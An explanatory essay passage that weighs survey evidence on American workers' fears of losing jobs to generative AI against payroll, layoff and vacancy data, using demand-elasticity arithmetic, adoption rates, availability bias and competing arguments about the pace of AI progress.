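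A closer test would compare white-collar occupations with one another. If AI caused most of the shortfall, employment should have fallen furthest below its earlier trend in the jobs AI can do best, and the gap should have opened as employers adopted it. The payroll records show that employment fell among young workers in graduate-heavy occupations, but the decline varied little with an occupation's exposure to AI. This suggests that either something other than AI is reducing graduate hiring or exposure scores are a poor guide to which office jobs AI affects.

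## Why worry and measured job loss differ

In March 2026, American workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also examined government surveys and job postings up to 2025, and found no statistically significant rise in layoffs or fall in postings in the occupations more exposed to AI.

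Taken literally, workers' expectations imply that 20% of about 160 million workers would lose their jobs to AI over two years. That is 32 million people, or 1.3 million a month. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people a month for all reasons. AI accounts for about 17,000 of those, according to an estimate based on Gallup's survey of laid-off workers. Workers' expectations imply nearly 80 times as many. Several factors could contribute to this gap at once.

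### Other people's jobs, and jobs in 2046

Most of the well-known poll results don't conflict with the employment data. In one poll, 71% of adults expect fewer jobs within twenty years. That period isn't over, so the difference in timing explains the whole gap between that poll and the employment data.

Pollsters also find more worry about AI when they ask about the economy than when they ask people about their own jobs. According to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*, a YouGov survey for the training company Udemy found that 72% of Americans worried about AI's effect on the economy and 47% about their own job. In Britain the figures were 70% and 39%.

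Neither explanation accounts well for the 20%, because Hartley and colleagues asked about the worker's own job and set a deadline of March 2028. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to cause more than three quarters as many job losses as employers now cause for all reasons combined, and those losses would have to start almost immediately.

Workers' estimates vary widely around the average. Among workers who don't use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%, as did 40% of those who do. That is about half of all workers, so the other half's estimates must average more than a third. Some of them probably answered 50% because they had no idea. The typical worker is therefore much less worried than the average suggests.

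The 20% also fits badly with what workers expect when the question doesn't mention AI. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13%. The actual rate was 16%, so workers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. A 13% annual chance comes to about 24% over two years, so if both surveys were accurate, AI would account for most of the job loss that workers expect. It seems more likely that naming AI in the question raised the answers. Hartley and colleagues write that 20% slightly exceeds the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes, but the 16% annual rate they report comes to about 29% over two years.

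### What makes the news

Layoffs make headlines, but jobs that firms leave unfilled do not, and there could be many more of them. If young workers' jobs in exposed occupations had grown as fast as their jobs in other occupations, total employment in ADP's payroll sample would be almost 1% higher. Nationwide, that would be at most 1.6 million jobs, about eight times the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. This upper limit assumes that AI caused the entire 19% gap and that the rest of the economy resembles ADP's clients. Even 1.6 million is only a twentieth of 32 million.

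A simulation shows how AI could reduce human employment without layoffs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, modelled 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, then let AI systems apply for the same jobs. The AI applicants saw every vacancy at once and applied to five firms in each period, while people found openings slowly. When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms dismissed nobody because it would have saved them nothing. Yet about 28 fewer people had jobs because AI filled so many of the vacancies. Fofanah invented the parameters, so the model shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

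New jobs are even harder to see. The Economist's figure of about a million jobs created by AI is a loose estimate, but a reader who hears about layoffs and never about new jobs for electricians will think the balance of jobs lost and gained is worse than it is. This could explain a lot of pessimism about the economy, but it explains less about people's fears for their own jobs, which they know better than journalists do.

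### Why saving labour need not cut jobs

During the nineteenth century, American textile workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but Americans came to buy a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so employment in the industry more than tripled. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses this history to argue that automation's effect on an industry's jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

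Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, a price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1.5%. Suppose AI saves a share s of the labour needed for each unit of output. The labour per unit falls to (1 − s) of its old level. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to (1 − s) of its old level. With a constant elasticity, sales change by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Employment is labour per unit times units sold, so

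new employment / old employment = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

If AI saves 30% of the labour, s = 0.3. At e = 0.5, the ratio of new to old employment is 0.7^0.5, or about 0.84, so the industry loses 16% of its jobs. At e = 1, the extra sales create exactly enough work to offset the labour saved. At e = 1.5, the ratio is 0.7^(−0.5), or about 1.20, so the industry needs 20% more workers, although each produces more than before.

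The result depends heavily on the assumptions about cost and price. The table shows the change in employment when AI saves 30% of the labour per unit.

| Assumption | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost and prices fall in step | −16% | 0% | +20% |
| Labour is half the cost and firms pass on the saving | −24% | −18% | −11% |
| Firms keep the saving and prices don't change | −30% | −30% | −30% |

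In the middle row, a 30% saving on labour lowers the price by only 15%, so customers have less reason to buy more. Employment would hold steady only if e were about 2.2. The top row's assumption is too optimistic for the many businesses with large costs besides wages, such as rent and materials. The bottom row applies to a firm with little competition, at least until a rival undercuts it.

A saving of 30% is also large by current standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, reports productivity gains from AI of 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. Producing 15% to 30% more per hour cuts the labour needed per unit by 13% to 23%. These gains apply to particular tasks, so the saving across a whole job is usually smaller.

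Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen argues that when cloth was expensive, each price cut let people buy clothes they had been doing without, and later curtains and other extras. Once most people had enough cloth, further price cuts hardly raised sales. The cloth industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes the decline mostly to technology and changing demand, and partly to foreign trade. An occupation could therefore grow for years with AI and shrink later. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) forecasts that automation may not cause mass unemployment but could force many workers into new industries and occupations.

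The formula also assumes that people still do the remaining work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this a condition for the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something after it becomes more efficient. Cheaper legal advice creates work for lawyers only if the extra clients need a lawyer. Fofanah's simulation drops that condition. When AI cost 70% of a human wage and the elasticity was 2, firms expanded by a quarter, but AI took over a third of all jobs and about 12 fewer people had work. The loss nearly vanished at an elasticity of 4, far above the 1 at which employment holds steady in Bessen's formula.

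Bessen's calculation holds customers' incomes constant, which is reasonable when one small industry changes, but economy-wide automation could raise or lower incomes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that households made richer by higher productivity may not buy more cars or fridges but will probably want more health care, which creates jobs in other industries. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a gloomier case, in which spending depends on workers' pay. Each firm automates to win sales from its rivals, but total revenue doesn't rise, although lower prices still let each dollar buy more. Better AI leads firms to automate even further past the level that would be best for everyone, which resembles the loop in the Citrini memo.

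Rising demand could explain why employment has held up in occupations where AI already saves a lot of time. Radiology is the best-known case. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and hospitals are short of radiologists, partly because scans are cheaper and partly because an ageing population needs more of them. Nobody has measured how strongly demand responds to lower prices for most of the work that chatbots do, so it could offset all of AI's effect on jobs, or only a little of it.

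### How slowly firms adopt

AI cannot displace many workers until employers use it for much of the work. People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could speed up, and Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives legal limits and the need for special software and human checking as reasons.

Fear of mistakes may slow firms too. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), four AI models rated 2,087 work activities on how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause, and a panel of 31 experts rated a sample of 100. Where the AI models disagreed most about the harm, experts in law and management rated it higher than the models did, at 2.86 against 2.51 on a five-point scale. Where all four models agreed, the same experts rated it slightly lower. The study's estimates of how far firms will automate each job also depend on Gao and Huang's rule that AI can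 never take over an activity that could kill somebody. The study is better evidence that managers are cautious in unclear cases than that their caution will protect any particular job.

Managers' own interests can also delay adoption. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, a video about displacement made managers less willing to bring AI into their teams, so alarming posts could slow the displacement they warn about.

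Rough arithmetic shows how much these delays matter. Hartley and colleagues found that between 35% and 40% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, and the median user spent five hours a week on it. If 36% of 160 million workers got 25% more done in those five hours, they would save 72 million hours a week, equal to 1.8 million full-time jobs, or 1.1% of employment. With no growth in demand, that would be the most displacement this kind of use could cause. The true ceiling may be higher, because heavy users raise the average above the median and the survey misses software that answers customers with no worker involved.

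Slow adoption could explain most of the gap between workers' fears and measured job losses. Unlike the argument about demand, this explanation gives workers no lasting reassurance, because the 1.8 million would become 14 million if every user worked with AI all week at the same gain, and more if the rest of the workforce did the same.

The length of the delay is uncertain. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI* (2025), a blog post about the Yale study, computers took nearly a decade to become common in offices. Chicago Booth Review cites research that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. Yet Hartley and colleagues found that the share of workers using it levelled off in the second half of 2025. People can sign up for a chatbot in a minute, but organisations take longer to change how they work. A bank that wants to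 process loans differently, for example, has to rewrite its procedures, test the results and satisfy its regulator.

### Judging risk by vivid examples

People tend to overrate a risk when examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call availability bias. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that people may think self-driving cars more dangerous than they are because crashes involving them get far more coverage than ordinary ones. The paper adds that risks seem larger when they arouse strong emotions. A dismissed animator's story could have the same effect, particularly when engagement ranking keeps showing similar ones, while a firm that keeps all its animators goes unnoticed.

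The closest direct evidence concerns robots. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered rewards for correct answers. Only about 12% could say, to within five, how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers. More than half guessed too high, and the pattern was similar in all three countries, although they differ considerably in how much they use robots. Of all respondents, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

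People who have read many stories about robots might well overestimate how many there are, but people also overestimate many small quantities they never think about, so the overestimate doesn't prove that vivid stories are the cause. The UC Merced experiment is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the forecast for 2060 raised worry significantly and the presumably more vivid one for 2026 did not.

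Hartley and colleagues propose workers' own experience of AI as a different source of fear. Among people who use AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week goes with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher, even among people in similar occupations. The more fearful users also used AI more for programming and mathematics and less for writing. A third of them had its help with writing, compared with nearly half of the less fearful users.

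Personal experience with AI at work explains who worries more, but not why the average is so high. Workers who don't use AI at work put their risk at 18%, compared with 25% for those who do. If all workers answered as non-users do, the average would fall by only about two points. The other 18 points must come from something else, perhaps news and social media, friends, or the way people answer questions about percentages. Nobody has separated these sources, so vivid examples could account for most of the fear or very little of it.

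### The case that the fear is exaggerated

Smith bases his argument on three effects of automation described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for workers. They also raise productivity, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. And they create new tasks. Power looms, for example, put master weavers out of work but needed technicians to run them. Smith thinks people who call AI a job-killer usually notice only the first effect, or assume without evidence that the other two are small.

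He supports this with the employment rate of people of prime working age (25 to 54), which is close to its record high. Tariffs and the war with Iran should have lowered that rate, so he sees no obvious outside boost that could be hiding job losses from AI. He also cites the economist Guy Berger, who found in August 2026 that software developers' share of the American labour force was near its record high, after years in which AI had learned to write code.

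The prime-age rate is a poor test of the strongest evidence of job losses, which is for workers aged 22 to 25, because nearly all of them are too young to be counted in that rate. Growth in the number of developers is also consistent with the payroll records, in which only the youngest developers lost ground. Data-centre construction boosts employment and could be hiding losses elsewhere, though Smith reasonably counts that boost in AI's favour.

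Past failed warnings support Smith's argument less than they seem to. Chicago Booth Review lists failed warnings as far back as 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Simon's forecast failed because the machines didn't arrive, so it gives no reassurance to people who think they are arriving now. Hinton's failed forecast is better evidence, because AI did learn to read scans and radiologists kept their jobs.

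Smith's claim is mostly about the present. In an earlier post, he called past panics false alarms but accepted that AI might start destroying jobs on a large scale "someday soon". Someone could agree with all of his evidence and still tell Pew that they expect fewer jobs in 2046.

### The case that the fear is a reasonable forecast

On this view, workers are looking ahead to what AI will be able to do, and AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. Recent evidence on its pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*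 (2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The argument about demand would also fail if AI could do whole jobs better than people, because firms could meet every extra order with more software.

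Workers' fears also partly match their jobs' exposure to AI. Jacobs found the most concern in white-collar jobs, and Hartley and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, against 16% for other workers. General panic alone would be less likely to produce these differences.

The estimated pace is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the opening of its story didn't mention that this applied only to well-defined tasks. That limit matters for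 jobs because a claims processor also deals with angry customers, missing documents and colleagues who don't reply.

The larger objection is that faster AI research doesn't by itself make firms such as insurers reorganise their work faster. If that reorganisation takes ten years, a model that arrives in one year instead of two brings the job losses forward by a year at most. But better models could also shorten the reorganisation. A worker has to copy text in and out of a chatbot, while an agent that can operate the firm's existing software requires the firm to change much less. The case for fear therefore depends on whether progress in AI removes the obstacles to using it, which data on the pace of research can't show.

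### The case that the data cannot settle it

In its review of the research, Brookings calls the evidence on AI's present effects inconclusive and the evidence about the future weaker still, because a result about one generation of models can be out of date before it is published. Researchers also study what they have data on, chiefly the demand for workers in existing occupations, so they may miss other effects, such as AI making it harder for applicants and employers to find each other. Because current AI can do parts of their own work, writers and analysts may be biased in how they describe everyone else's prospects.

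Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on job loss, but their results don't exclude a substantial one. They compared occupations by how much their exposure scores predicted workers would use AI. Where predicted use was ten percentage points higher, which corresponds to a beta score about 0.3 higher, the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points. That result is compatible with no change and with a rise as large as 0.37 points. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a normal month, so 0.37 points would be an increase of a third. Over two years, it would add up to about 9% of the workers in those occupations. Hartley and colleagues say they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. That is true of a 20% loss, but a 9% loss would still be a disaster for the people concerned.

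Hartley and colleagues' result for vacancies also depends on how they measure exposure. With the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, postings fell by 2.7% for every ten points of predicted use, which was not statistically significant. With Anthropic's scores, which draw on actual use, they fell by a statistically significant 11%. The researchers distrust the larger figure because firms that need to cut costs may adopt AI more eagerly, so cost-cutting may lead to AI use rather than result from it. Another researcher could reasonably prefer the larger figure, because actual use shows where AI is doing some work.

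The argument that the data are too coarse has a weakness, because people can use it to excuse any belief about job losses. Data that can miss a loss of 17,000 jobs a month would still detect a loss of a million, and they show no such loss. The data also become more useful over time, especially for checking forecasts with a deadline. If the average worker in the March 2026 survey was right, AI will have taken about 32 million American jobs by March 2028, a loss that existing surveys would detect.
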